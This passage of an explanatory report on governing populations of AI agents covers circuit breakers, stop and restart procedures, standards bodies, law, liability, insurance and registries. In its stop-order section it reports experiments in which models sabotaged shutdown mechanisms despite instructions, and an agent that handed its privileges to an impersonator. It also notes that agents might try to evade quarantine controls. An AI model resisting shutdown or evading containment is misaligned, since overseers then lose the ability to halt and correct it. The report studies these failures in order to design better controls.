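Under federated governance, the framework can make sharing a condition of entry. A marketplace could require members to submit identifiers within a day of a suspected incident. It could also require them to keep traces for a fixed period and release them for transactions in which both sides took part. Its operator already sees the platform's traffic and can calculate synchrony for everyone. In an open environment, nobody can impose such a condition, so a firm whose agents cause harm elsewhere may find out only if the victim makes the attack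 public, as Hugging Face did.

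## Slowing, stopping and restarting agents

An operator often has to respond to an alarm before anyone knows whether it is real. Shutting down the whole population would prevent further harm, but it would also stop every agent that is working properly. A milder response would interrupt less of that work, but it may be too weak if the alarm is real.

### Four levels of response

Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers for markets of agents, which are automatic rules that slow or halt activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. The response grows stronger in stages. The table combines their proposal with a plausible division of authority in a marketplace:

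| Response | Trigger | Who may order it | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher transaction costs | Transactions rise sharply in one sub-market | Software, under published rules | Owners pay more, and agents may skip useful messages |
| Rate limit | One agent or group sends far more requests than usual | Software, though an on-call operator can lift the limit | Honest work slows down, and urgent tasks may miss deadlines |
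| Quarantine of an agent or sub-market | An agent breaks a clear rule, or a group takes over much of the computing power | The agent's owner or an on-call operator | Customers lose a service, and agents waiting for its output stall |
| General pause | Harm spreads between sub-markets, or nobody can find its source | A named senior person, or software at extreme thresholds | All non-essential work stops |

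Weak evidence can justify only a cheap response. Let *q* be the probability that the alarm is real, *H* the harm the response would prevent, and *C* its cost if the alarm is false. The response is worthwhile if

*qH* > (1 − *q*)*C*

In the marketplace with a million interactions a day, about 1% of alerts were real. At that rate, a response that would prevent $10,000 of harm is worthwhile only if a false alarm costs less than about $101. A brief rate limit might cost less than that. If an unnecessary general pause costs $50,000 and a justified one prevents $1 million of harm, a pause is worthwhile only if the alarm has at least a 4.8% chance of being real.

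A rate limit may only delay a cascade, because it slows the spread without lowering the reproduction number, *R*. If a limit lengthens each step from one minute to ten, an error takes 200 minutes instead of 20 to travel twenty steps, which gives people more time to find its source. Quarantine can stop the cascade by cutting off the affected agents.

Thresholds for stopping agents are hard to set. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing economies of autonomous agents, allows each agent 40 tool calls per task by default and freezes any agent whose reasoning deviates from its mandate by more than two standard deviations. Human adjudicators can change both values. If ordinary deviations followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of checks on healthy agents would exceed the deviation limit. If 1,000 healthy agents were each checked once an hour, about 23 would be wrongly frozen every hour.

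A response can also be only as narrow as the operator's controls allow. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Perez (2026), recounts that Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality.

### Circuit breakers on stock exchanges

On 6 May 2010, a fund manager's program began selling E-Mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. It was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High-speed traders bought the contracts and then traded them back and forth. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.

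At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes how selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover, although the program kept selling until 2:51. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points that day but closed only 348 points down.

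The pause covered only one market, and a second crisis hit individual stocks at about the same time. The SEC, the US securities regulator, then worked with exchanges to introduce rules that pause trading in a single stock when its price moves too far.

Other breakers cover the whole US stock market. Trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. At 20%, the market closes for the day. The 15-minute pauses do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. The 7% breaker halted trading on four days in March 2020, and the index did not fall 13% on any of them.

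China's breaker was much less successful. From January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index reached both limits on 4 January, the first day of trading under the new rule. On 7 January, it reached the first limit at 9:42 a.m. and the second soon after trading resumed. Trading lasted only 13 minutes that day, according to Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016). The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. According to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), the regulator's spokesman said the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good.

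The Conversation's *China's stock market is in for a turbulent 2016* (2016) explains that shareholders who expect a trading halt have a reason to sell before it starts, because they can't sell during it. Economists call this the magnet effect. China's limits were so close together that, after the first pause, the index had to fall only another 2.1% to close the market. In the United States, the index has to fall another 6.5% just to trigger the second pause. Prices in China were already falling for other reasons, so it is disputed how much of the selling came from the magnet effect.

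### What carries over to agents

A pause is most useful if participants change something during it. According to the official findings on the 2010 crash, reproduced in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), the five-second pause gave traders time to reassess their strategies and algorithms time to reset. AI agents that resume with the same instructions and information may repeat their earlier behavior, as OpenAI's did when they built a new message board after the July restart. Operators should therefore use a pause to make changes, such as correcting a false file or removing a permission. The pause will need to be much longer than five seconds if a person has to find the fault first.

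The magnet effect could also occur among agents. If agents know that a marketplace pauses at a certain number of orders an hour, they have a reason to order early. Wide gaps between thresholds would reduce this incentive. Setting the limit at random would make the pause harder to anticipate, but cautious agents might then order even earlier.

Other features of exchanges do not carry over to agents. Exchanges can use prices as a common measure of trouble, but agents act through many services that have no such measure. A pause can also catch an agent halfway through a task, whereas a trade has either happened or not. Even a 15-minute pause may spoil goods if the agent is controlling a refrigerated delivery. Perez compares this kind of problem to a chemical plant, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the release it was meant to prevent. Before an emergency, an operator should therefore decide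 which activities must continue and where the rest can safely stop.

Experiments on AI agents have tested narrower stops, but the case for pausing a whole population rests on analogy and simulation.

### A stop order, step by step

In the Lisbon example, a traveller's trip agent delegated work to a hotel agent, which hired another company's booking agent. Suppose the traveller discovers that the trip agent has the wrong dates. A safe stop has six steps:

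1. Verify who issued the stop order.
2. Prevent the agents from delegating more work.
3. Find every sub-task and every agent that has used the wrong dates.
4. Block payments and bookings at the point where they take effect.
5. Finish, cancel or reverse every transaction in progress.
6. Confirm that nothing is still running.

Verification matters because agents can obey the wrong person. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had copied its owner's display name. Agents can also resist a genuine order. In experiments that Perez cites, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when told to allow it. Resistance was much rarer, at about 16%, in a benchmark of realistic, harmless tasks. Operators can test their own agents with the method in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), which sends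 a halt after an agent's first or second command and counts the commands that follow. But to stop an agent, operators should rely on controls it cannot change, such as revoking its credentials.

The second step comes before the third because a list of sub-tasks is soon out of date if agents can keep adding to it. A record of delegation misses agents that only read the wrong dates in a shared calendar, so Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, also record what each agent has read. Sub-agents can keep running after their supervisor stops. Reid and colleagues recommend passing shutdown signals down to them automatically and limiting how long each agent can run, in case a signal fails.

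Blocking actions where they take effect is necessary because the stop controls in agent software are unreliable. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the approval, cancellation and timeout controls in six popular frameworks and found gaps in all of them. In five, a pause for human approval stopped one action while another in the same step went ahead. The trip agent could pay for a hotel while waiting for the traveller to approve a flight. When Khan ran live models on unmodified frameworks, this failure occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs. It did not occur in more natural customer-service tasks, where the models made changes one at a time.

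Khan's remedy is a separate gate that every external action must pass through. In tests, the gate blocked all violations and added about a millisecond to each action, but it cannot block an action that bypasses it.

A block also has to arrive in time. Zhan and colleagues count on one only if

*t* + *β* + *L* < *d*

where *t* is the current time, *β* a safety allowance, *L* the expected delay in delivering the command, and *d* the earliest time the action could take effect. With their default values of 50 milliseconds for *β* and 400 for *L*, the system can plan to stop a payment due in one second but not one due in 300 milliseconds. Even this is only an estimate, since 1% of commands to their busiest site took about 2.3 seconds or longer.

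The fifth step depends on how far each transaction has gone. If the hotel has reserved a room but not charged for it, the system can release the room. If the hotel has taken the money but not confirmed the room, stopping would leave the traveller without the money or a room, so the system should either complete the booking and change the dates or obtain a refund. The operator should set these rules in advance, because the agent it is stopping may be at fault.

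### When another organisation runs the sub-tasks

The traveller cannot switch off another company's booking agent. A2A lets one agent ask another to cancel a task, but an acknowledgement does not prove that the work has stopped. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how a stop can fail even after the controller receives a successful cancellation response, revokes the agent's credential and sees its own process exit. A queue at another company may already have accepted a message, which a worker there then turns into a booking.

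The protocol first retires the old authority so that nobody can issue new grants under it. Each company then installs a fence, which rejects any later action that relies on that authority. Finally, each company signs an account of what it accepted before the fence and which messages it sent and received.

Message counts matter because two companies can both truthfully report having no pending work while a request is still travelling between them. If the hotel agent sent 14 requests and the booking company can account for only 13, the stop is incomplete. The protocol reports one of three results: stopped, not stopped or indeterminate. It never treats a lack of response as "stopped", however long the silence lasts.

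In Zhu and Wang's tests, an action scheduled before the stop still went through in two runs that relied on cancellation and in one that only retired the authority. It was rejected in two runs that also used a fence. These tests did not involve real outside companies, which may refuse to install fences or sign accounts.

If the booking company refuses, the traveller has to rely on controls on their own side of the transaction, such as asking the card issuer to decline the payment. Under federated governance, a marketplace can require its members to support stops. It can also hold transactions for a clearance period, as Reid and colleagues suggest. With a one-hour hold, a stop order that arrives after 30 minutes can still prevent the payment. In an open environment, the owner's main protection is to set a limit on how much an agent can commit before the agent is sent out.

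### Tests of selective stops

Zhan and colleagues compared several ways to stop an error after other agents had read it. Airlock's quarantine freezes every agent the error has reached. Its selective cut looks for the cheapest set of blocks that leaves no path from the faulty data to a protected action, such as a payment or a command to a device. They also tested the built-in controls of A2A and LangGraph:

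| Response | Runs with no faulty action after the alarm | Healthy work kept without repeating it (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A: cancel all agents | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph: return to an earlier checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock: quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock: selective cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling only the faulty agent usually failed because other agents had already read its output. Airlock's two methods, quarantine and the selective cut, showed no statistically significant difference in a paired comparison. The difference grew when affected agents kept creating new tasks, with quarantine keeping 54% of healthy work and the selective cut keeping all of it.

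These comparisons used scripted workers, but the researchers also ran 161 tests with language models that prepared meeting rooms and controlled real lamps. They planted a false calendar booking, and both Airlock methods prevented every wrong lamp command and announcement after the alarm. When the error began with the main planning agent, the system answered none of a user's six questions under quarantine, but answered five correctly under the selective cut.

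An agent that stays available can also keep spreading its mistakes. In a related test where the alarm came late, the selective cut protected the lamps but let through about 33 answers per run that used a corrupted schedule, while quarantine let none through.

The main comparisons gave every method an accurate alarm, so they do not measure the effects of false alarms. Airlock also relies on agents not trying to evade it, and the agents in the July incident might have tried to. Scale is also a problem. With 63 sites, records reached the central controller 52 to 91 seconds late, and only 1 of 22 runs avoided faulty actions after the alarm.

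### Restarting safely

An agent with corrupted memory can reintroduce an error as soon as it restarts. In the test with the corrupted schedule, no method restored correct answers when the alarm came late, because the schedule was already in the assistant's memory. The operator therefore has to correct or roll back the memory before restarting the agent.

Rolling an agent back to an earlier state does not undo its actions in the outside world, so the agent may repeat them. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, returning LangGraph to an earlier checkpoint repeated 25 external actions. Khan found that LangGraph could also repeat an action when a paused run resumed. To prevent a duplicate payment, for example, the system can give each intended payment a permanent identifier, and the payment service can reject any identifier it has already processed.

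Agents should not all restart at once, because releasing all the requests that built up during the pause could overload the service and set off the rate alarm again. Suppose 1,000 agents each normally make one request a minute, and a 15-minute pause leaves 15,000 requests waiting. If the service can handle 1,500 requests a minute while the agents keep making 1,000 new ones, the backlog takes 30 minutes to clear. The operator can discard requests that are no longer needed, restart a small group of agents, check its behaviour and then add more.

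Agents should restart only when there is evidence that the fault is under control. Tomašev and colleagues would allow full operation only after someone has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. Anthropic restored its withdrawn models in stages, with full access on 1 July 2026, after training a filter to block the demonstrated way around their safeguards. If the alarm was false, the operator should still check for expired permissions and missed deadlines before letting agents continue.

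## Who sets the standards and the law

A booking company that ignores another firm's stop order breaks no rule unless a standard, a contract or a law requires it to cooperate. Companies that sell agents write most of the standards. Legislatures write the laws, which so far mainly cover single AI systems and the firms that make them.

### Who decides what A2A says

Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in June 2025. In August 2026, Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* reported that A2A was moving to the Agentic AI Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation devoted to agents, which already hosted MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation had grown from fewer than 40 members in December 2025 to more than 250. Its top-tier members, according to FlowHunt's *AI Agents Just Got a Shared Standard*, are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic,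 Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

A Technical Steering Committee manages the A2A standard, and membership of the foundation does not carry a vote on its wording. PyTorchKR's *A2A 프로토콜* (2026), a Korean introduction to the protocol, lists the committee's eight member companies: Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. Anyone can propose a change in the project's public repository. Linux Foundation projects usually seek consensus first and, if that fails, decide by majority with one vote per committee member, so five votes would settle a dispute if all eight were present.

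A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) argues that this arrangement keeps a single vendor from constraining the standard. That is a gain for anyone who worried about Google's control. But all eight companies sell technology to businesses, and small suppliers, consumers and regulators have no seat.

Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, found gaps in A2A when they moved three specialist agents behind it. They reported in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that A2A did not carry the identity of the person asking a question, or enough information about an answer's origin for a second person to check it. The engineers would still choose A2A. They can suggest a fix, but the committee decides whether to add it to the core standard.

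### Bodies without a vote, and bodies where countries vote

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's basic protocols, has no members and holds no formal votes on proposals. An individual submits a draft. If a working group adopts it, participants argue on a public mailing list until the group's chairs judge that there is "rough consensus", meaning the group has dealt with the serious objections even if some people still disagree. After a wider call for comments, a steering group reviews the text, and one of its members can hold it up until the authors resolve a specific problem.

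Most drafts never get that far. Tsoi (2026), *AgentCard*, describes a format in which agents declare their identity, abilities, addresses and prices, and has almost the same name as A2A's Agent Card. An individual submitted the draft in April 2026, and it was due to expire on 25 October. A company that advertises "an IETF draft" may therefore have only a document that someone uploaded.

At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), countries vote through their national standards bodies. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 participating members vote and 22 approve, the draft fails despite 73% support, because the eight votes against are more than a quarter. This rule protects minorities and makes ISO slow, so ISO is better suited to standardizing terminology than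 a message format that changes every few months.

| Body | Who decides | Work that bears on agents |
|---|---|---|
| IETF | Chairs judge consensus; a steering group approves | Proving which automated client is visiting a website |
| World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) | Member organisations review proposed standards | How software behaves on the web |
| Ecma International | Member companies vote in a general assembly | NLIP, the format for natural-language messages |
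| ISO | National bodies vote | Shared terms and management standards |
| US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | The agency, after public comment | Voluntary guidance on managing AI risks |

In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) found less direct duplication between the IETF and W3C than an outsider might expect. One IETF group is working on how publishers state whether AI systems may use their content. Its work doesn't cover enforcement or how to identify crawlers. A second group, Web Bot Auth, is working on identification.

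Industry groups overlap more. In online advertising, two rival agent standards, AAMP and AdCP, cover 13 of the same functions, including agent identity and registries, according to PPC Land's *Rival agentic ad protocols overlap on 13 functions, IAB Tech Lab says* (2026). This duplication creates extra work. An advertising executive quoted in Rijo's *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale* (2026) estimated that custom connections for one kind of deal take 250 to 350 days of work, compared with 50 on a shared standard.

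### Support, publication and use

Supporters of A2A usually cite the number of organisations that back it, though an organisation can support a standard without running any agents on it. Google reported that more than 100 companies supported A2A in June 2025. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported more than 150 organisations in April 2026, with production use in several industries.

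In November 2026, a picture caption in Rijo (2026), *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, gave a much smaller figure, stating that "only 5 of 22 AI firms use it". This figure is too weak to support a claim about the industry. The caption doesn't identify the 22 firms or whoever counted them, so it is unclear whether "use" means selling a product that supports A2A or running one. Even if the 22 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 43%.

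Published Agent Cards are easier to check, because a program can look for them on company websites. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) checked a catalogue of 22,341 software interface providers this way in August 2026. It found cards from 65 organisations (0.3%), and software that follows the standard could read only ten of those cards. Some cards used lists where the standard requires labelled fields. Organisations with the best practices in other areas were more likely to have a faulty card, because they had published early and nobody had told them about the errors. Publishers get no response when they post a card, and no registry checks it.

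Later counts are much higher. In September, *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, on a related website, listed 421 providers with a card, 258 of them conformant. Lane (2026) refers to 934 conformant cards by November in *X Has A Docs Platform Agent Card. What Reddit And Meta Publish*.

Much of that growth may have little to do with agents trading with each other. Most of the companies in Lane's series had a card with one generic skill, served by the host of their documentation. One such host could add hundreds of these cards in a single update. Lane (2026) describes the marketplace OpenSea as an exception in *OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work*, but could not say the same of two of its competitors. But public counts also miss companies that use A2A only between their own departments, because those companies have no reason to publish a card.

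MCP has spread further than A2A. Dubach's *MCP vs A2A in 2026* cites Anthropic's own count of more than 10,000 active public MCP servers in December 2025. A firm can benefit from connecting an agent to a tool even if no other firm does, whereas A2A becomes valuable only when other firms adopt it too.

### What the law requires of agents that interact

The EU's AI Act (2024) assigns most of its duties to the provider, who supplies an AI system, and the deployer, who uses it. For high-risk uses such as hiring, the provider must make the system as resilient as possible to errors arising from its interaction with people or other systems, and document how it can interact with other AI systems. If a hiring agent accepted a false reference from a candidate's agent, this could therefore raise the question of whether the hiring agent's provider had met these duties.

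Each of those duties applies to the provider of a single system. The Act defines no role for a party responsible for a population of agents, and a marketplace that only hosts other companies' agents does not obviously count as their provider or deployer. An agent that buys industrial parts would also usually fall outside the high-risk category.

The Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is addressed to companies that provide the underlying models, goes a little further. In *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025) describe it as the first governance framework to acknowledge risks from interactions between agents. Both work at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which campaigns for such rules, and they say the code is only part of what is needed. A model provider can test how its model behaves among other agents, but it cannot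 see how thousands of customers later connect agents built on it.

Three American states regulate the developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, gives them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. The duties fall on the firm that built the model, so if a retailer uses a pricing agent built on someone else's model, and that agent and a rival's settle on high prices, the retailer does not have to report it under these laws. Competition law might still apply to the retailer.

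Official guidance deals with agents more directly but is not binding. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to limit what an agent can access, keep people accountable for it and test agents both separately and together. Also in 2026, Australia's cyber-security agency and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) jointly advised starting with low-risk tasks and narrow permissions. LatticeFlow AI, a company that sells AI assessments, has turned such advice into a list of controls. One control requires human approval before irreversible actions, such as payments, with the level of approval depending on the risk.

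Such advice helps a firm with its own agents, but it gives the firm no claim against another party whose agent has no limits.

Regulators may tighten this by asking for evidence. The UK's data-protection regulator sent 30 questions to companies that build and deploy agents, with answers due by 20 November 2026. The questions covered tamper-evident logs, how user sessions are isolated from one another, and six-part agent identifiers, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*. Eon's experience suggests that a firm relying on plain A2A would struggle to answer some of them, because the protocol does not record whom an agent is acting for when it makes a request.

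### Five areas for action

In September 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation published a memo based on a workshop it had held in Paris with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The workshop brought together 40 experts. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* sets out five areas for action, and the last column here adds a plausible candidate to go first in each:

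| Area | What the memo calls for | Who could start |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Standard agent IDs and model registries | Marketplaces and payment companies |
| Evaluate | Tests of agents together, including for conflict, collusion and hostile influence | Model developers and government institutes |
| Monitor | Continuous monitoring and automatic containment | Whoever runs the medium |
| Report | Ways to report incidents before they become wider failures | Regulators |
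| Incentivise | Liability rules, insurance and purchasing standards | Large buyers, then legislatures |

The memo's areas depend on one another. An insurer cannot price a risk without incident reports, and those reports are of little use without IDs to show which agent sent a request. Purchasing standards are probably the fastest to introduce, since a government department that buys agents can require traces in its next contract without waiting for a new law.

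Deciding who should carry out these actions is harder than listing them. The foundation held a later seminar, *When AI Agents Meet*, on which actors are best placed to carry out each action and how to coordinate them.

Kolt (2026), a legal scholar, treats AI agents as a version of the principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another but knows more and has some freedom to choose. The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that these may not work on agents whose decisions nobody can interpret and that act at unprecedented speed and scale. The objection is strongest against remedies that rely on a person following each decision. Payment software, by contrast, can enforce a spending limit without any insight into the agent's reasons.

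### Incidents that no single company can see

Most reporting rules rely on one company knowing that it has had an incident. Harm from interacting agents can be too spread out for any one company to recognize. Suppose a flaw in how shopping agents and sellers' agents negotiate costs 10,000 customers $50 each. The total is $500,000, but each of 200 sellers sees about 50 small complaints, and no seller has a reason to file a report.

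The thresholds in current law are far above the small early cases that the memo wants people to report. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. High thresholds keep trivial reports out, but they also exclude those early cases.

A lower tier of short reports would fill part of the gap. Each firm could send the agents' identifiers, the trace IDs, the time and the type of fault to one recipient, which would look for matches among the reports. This recipient might have connected OpenAI's and Hugging Face's evidence about the July 2026 attack sooner if both companies had reported it.

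Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz compare tracking AI systems to tracking ships, which broadcast their position, speed and identity, and argue for unique AI system IDs and central incident reporting. Ships are easier to track, though, because they cannot copy themselves and they stay under one flag long enough for someone to board them. *Governing AI Agents* also calls for incident reporting and for open standards on identification, and notes that agents operating across borders raise additional disputes. If the buyer, the seller and the server are in three different countries, all three regulators may expect a report, or each may leave the matter to the others.

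### Who pays when several agents cause harm

An AI agent has no money and no legal personality, so a victim has to claim from a person or a company. When only one agent is involved, it is often easy to tell who is liable. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice about refunds that its website chatbot gave, and rejected the idea that the chatbot might be responsible for itself. Agency law can also bind a principal to a deal it never approved, if the principal's own conduct gave the other side good reason to believe that the agent had authority.

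The claim is harder when several agents are involved. Suppose a manufacturer's agent sends an ambiguous order, a supplier's agent misreads it, and a carrier's agent ignores a warning about the weight. The delivery does $100,000 of damage to a neighbour's building. A court finds the manufacturer 50% at fault, the supplier 30% and the carrier 20%, but the manufacturer is bankrupt.

| Rule | Supplier pays | Carrier pays | Neighbour recovers |
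|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability: each firm owes only its share | $30,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Joint and several liability: each firm owes the whole sum, then they divide it by fault | $60,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |

Joint liability protects the victim and gives solvent companies a reason to check who else is in the chain. It may also make these companies refuse to deal with small operators, who are the most likely to go bankrupt. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, imposes joint liability for products, including software, so an injured person can claim the full amount from any responsible company. The directive protects only individuals, so a factory that loses a week's production would still have to rely on its contracts and ordinary negligence law.

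Fault is difficult to establish. Courts commonly ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. If the accident required all three mistakes, this test implicates every firm. But if the supplier's misreading and the carrier's error would each have caused the damage alone, both firms escape liability under the test, and courts have to use a different one. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, adds that courts struggle to decide whether harm was foreseeable when an opaque agent acts at machine speed against its designer's intent.

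A firm's share of the blame also affects how careful it is. American courts sometimes test negligence with the Hand formula, named after the judge who proposed it in 1947. A defendant is negligent if

*B* < *P* · *L*

where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the reduction in the probability of harm and *L* the size of the harm. Suppose a weight check would cost the carrier $3,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a $100,000 accident by five percentage points. The check is worth $5,000, so a careful carrier would buy it. But a carrier that expects to pay 20% of any damage saves only $1,000 and does not. If a court would instead put most of the damage on whoever skipped a worthwhile check, the carrier has a reason to pay for it.

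Applying this rule requires evidence of what each agent did, and firms may prefer not to keep any. If the supplier was at fault, it would certainly pay its $30,000 with complete logs. Without them it would lose in court only 40% of the time, so its expected cost would be $12,000. ITU describes proposals for a safe harbour, which would reduce liability for deployers who log and disclose their agents' activity. In this example, liability would have to fall by at least 60% before the supplier preferred to keep logs, and the neighbour could lose $18,000 as a result. Courts could avoid that cost by presuming fault when a firm cannot produce records it should have kept. Innocent firms would then want logs too, to show that they were not at fault.

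### Insuring agents that fail together

Insurance would pay the neighbour even if the manufacturer went bankrupt. An insurer can also demand precautions that no law requires, such as spending limits or a tested way to stop an agent. But agents are difficult to insure because many of them run on the same few models.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance each year of making a $100,000 claim. It expects to pay $1 million a year. If the claims are independent, the yearly total typically differs from that by about $315,000, and modest reserves are enough. With a correlation of only 0.1 between any two firms' claims, the typical difference is about $3.2 million. In the extreme case, where one flaw affects every firm at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the remaining year.

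The expected cost is $1 million in all three cases, but the premiums cannot be the same because the insurer needs far more capital in the second and third. The insurer could cap the total it pays for any one model failure, but this would leave firms uncovered when they most need insurance. It could also charge more to clients that all use the same model, though mixing models causes compatibility faults. A government might have to cover the largest losses.

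With separate policies, the manufacturer's, supplier's and carrier's insurers can also blame one another's clients while the neighbour waits to be paid. Large building projects often avoid this with one policy that covers every contractor on the site. A marketplace could do the same for agents, paying the victim first and working out each party's share afterwards. If one order in 10,000 caused a loss of $20,000, cover would cost $2 an order before overheads. Shared cover requires someone to run the marketplace, so in an open environment the victim's own insurance may be the only policy anyone can find.

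### One registry or many

A single registry of agents would simplify identification, reporting and insurance. A regulator could ban an agent everywhere in one step, checkers could correct faulty entries, and nobody would have to build the same connection twice. A2A, however, has no central operator, and its specification defines no standard way to query a registry.

The case against a single registry is that whoever controls it can decide who does business. A dominant company could delay a rival's registration or set fees that only large firms can afford, and a government could remove a critic's agents. In *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*, Edwards (2026) calls the current contest among protocols a land grab. According to Digiday, critics of AdCP, one of the advertising standards, warn that even open protocols could shift existing power among platforms and publishers without dismantling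 it.

Several registries reduce the danger of total capture, but how they recognise one another matters more than how many there are. Suppose each registry has a 10% chance of falling under the control of someone dishonest, independently of the others:

| Arrangement | Chance that a dishonest controller can admit bad agents |
|---|---|
| One registry | 10% |
| Five registries, any one of which is enough | 41% |
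| Five registries, three of which must agree | 0.9% |

The second arrangement is worse than a single registry at keeping bad agents out, because an attacker needs to get past only the weakest of the five. The same problem has occurred on the web, where many companies can issue the certificates that authenticate websites. In 2011 attackers broke into one of these companies, the Dutch firm DigiNotar, and issued themselves a false certificate for Google. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and most now require issuers to record new certificates in public logs, where anyone can spot a false one.

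The third arrangement is much safer, but it requires honest owners to register three times, which burdens small operators most. It also gives the registries more power to exclude agents, since any three can keep an agent out by refusing to register it. The 0.9% figure assumes that the registries fail independently. If the same few technology companies fund and staff all five, the registries are likely to fail together, and the risk moves back towards 10%.

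Registries could reasonably share one format for identifiers, bans and incident reports without sharing control. A ban in one registry would be visible in the others within minutes, and each would decide whether to follow it. High-value transactions could require agreement among several registries, while a $20 museum ticket could need approval from only one. Someone would still have to maintain the shared format, and for A2A that would be the committee of eight companies.

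## Who oversees the overseers

A marketplace operator that fines colluding agents could overlook offences by its best customers. Members might appoint an auditor to prevent this, but the auditor could be careless or take bribes, so someone would have to check the auditor too. The same is true of each new overseer, which creates an infinite regress.

Auditing the auditors adds little work if each auditor rechecks a tenth of the previous auditor's work. For 1,000 original checks, that means 100 second checks, 10 third checks and one fourth check. Even an endless chain would add only about 11% to the number of original checks, so workload is not the main difficulty.

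The last auditor in a chain is harder to oversee because nobody checks its work. Suppose the third auditor is the last and cares only about pay and effort. It can approve everything without looking, so the second auditor has no reason to work carefully, and then neither does the first. The whole chain fails unless something other than another auditor keeps the last one honest.

### Where a chain of guardians can end

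The economist Leonid Hurwicz conceded in his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available" but argued that a short chain of guardians can still work.

Some rules need no guardian. Hurwicz's example is a car park with spikes that puncture the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. Payment software can similarly enforce a spending limit on agents by declining every transaction over it, although someone still has to control who can change the limit.

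A chain of oversight can also end with people who would behave honestly without supervision and have enough power or standing to restrain those below them. Hurwicz calls these people intervenors and thinks they exist but are rare. Well-functioning societies try to choose their judges from among them.

Self-interest may be enough where intervenors are missing. Suppose police officers and their supervisors are corrupt, but the supervisors are elected. Voters harmed by the corruption can remove the supervisors, which gives the supervisors a reason to control the officers. In another of Hurwicz's examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up through two levels of supervisors. Senior judicial officials then set up a sting, which advanced their own careers.

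In a marketplace for agents, the agents' principals are the closest equivalent to voters. They can move their business elsewhere, or vote out the operator if the rules allow it. But they first need to know that something is wrong, and principals who each lose a little may never connect their loss to the operator.

Finally, Hurwicz suggests closing the chain into a circle. One guard protects the treasure, a second watches the first, a third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. Every guard is watched, but this works only if being watched makes the guards behave honestly. The three could still agree to steal the treasure and share it.

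### Paying a monitor to look

Elections and stings deal with dishonest monitors. A monitor may also not bother to look, which is hard to detect when violations are rare. An airport inspector who daydreams and one who studies every bag will usually both report finding nothing.

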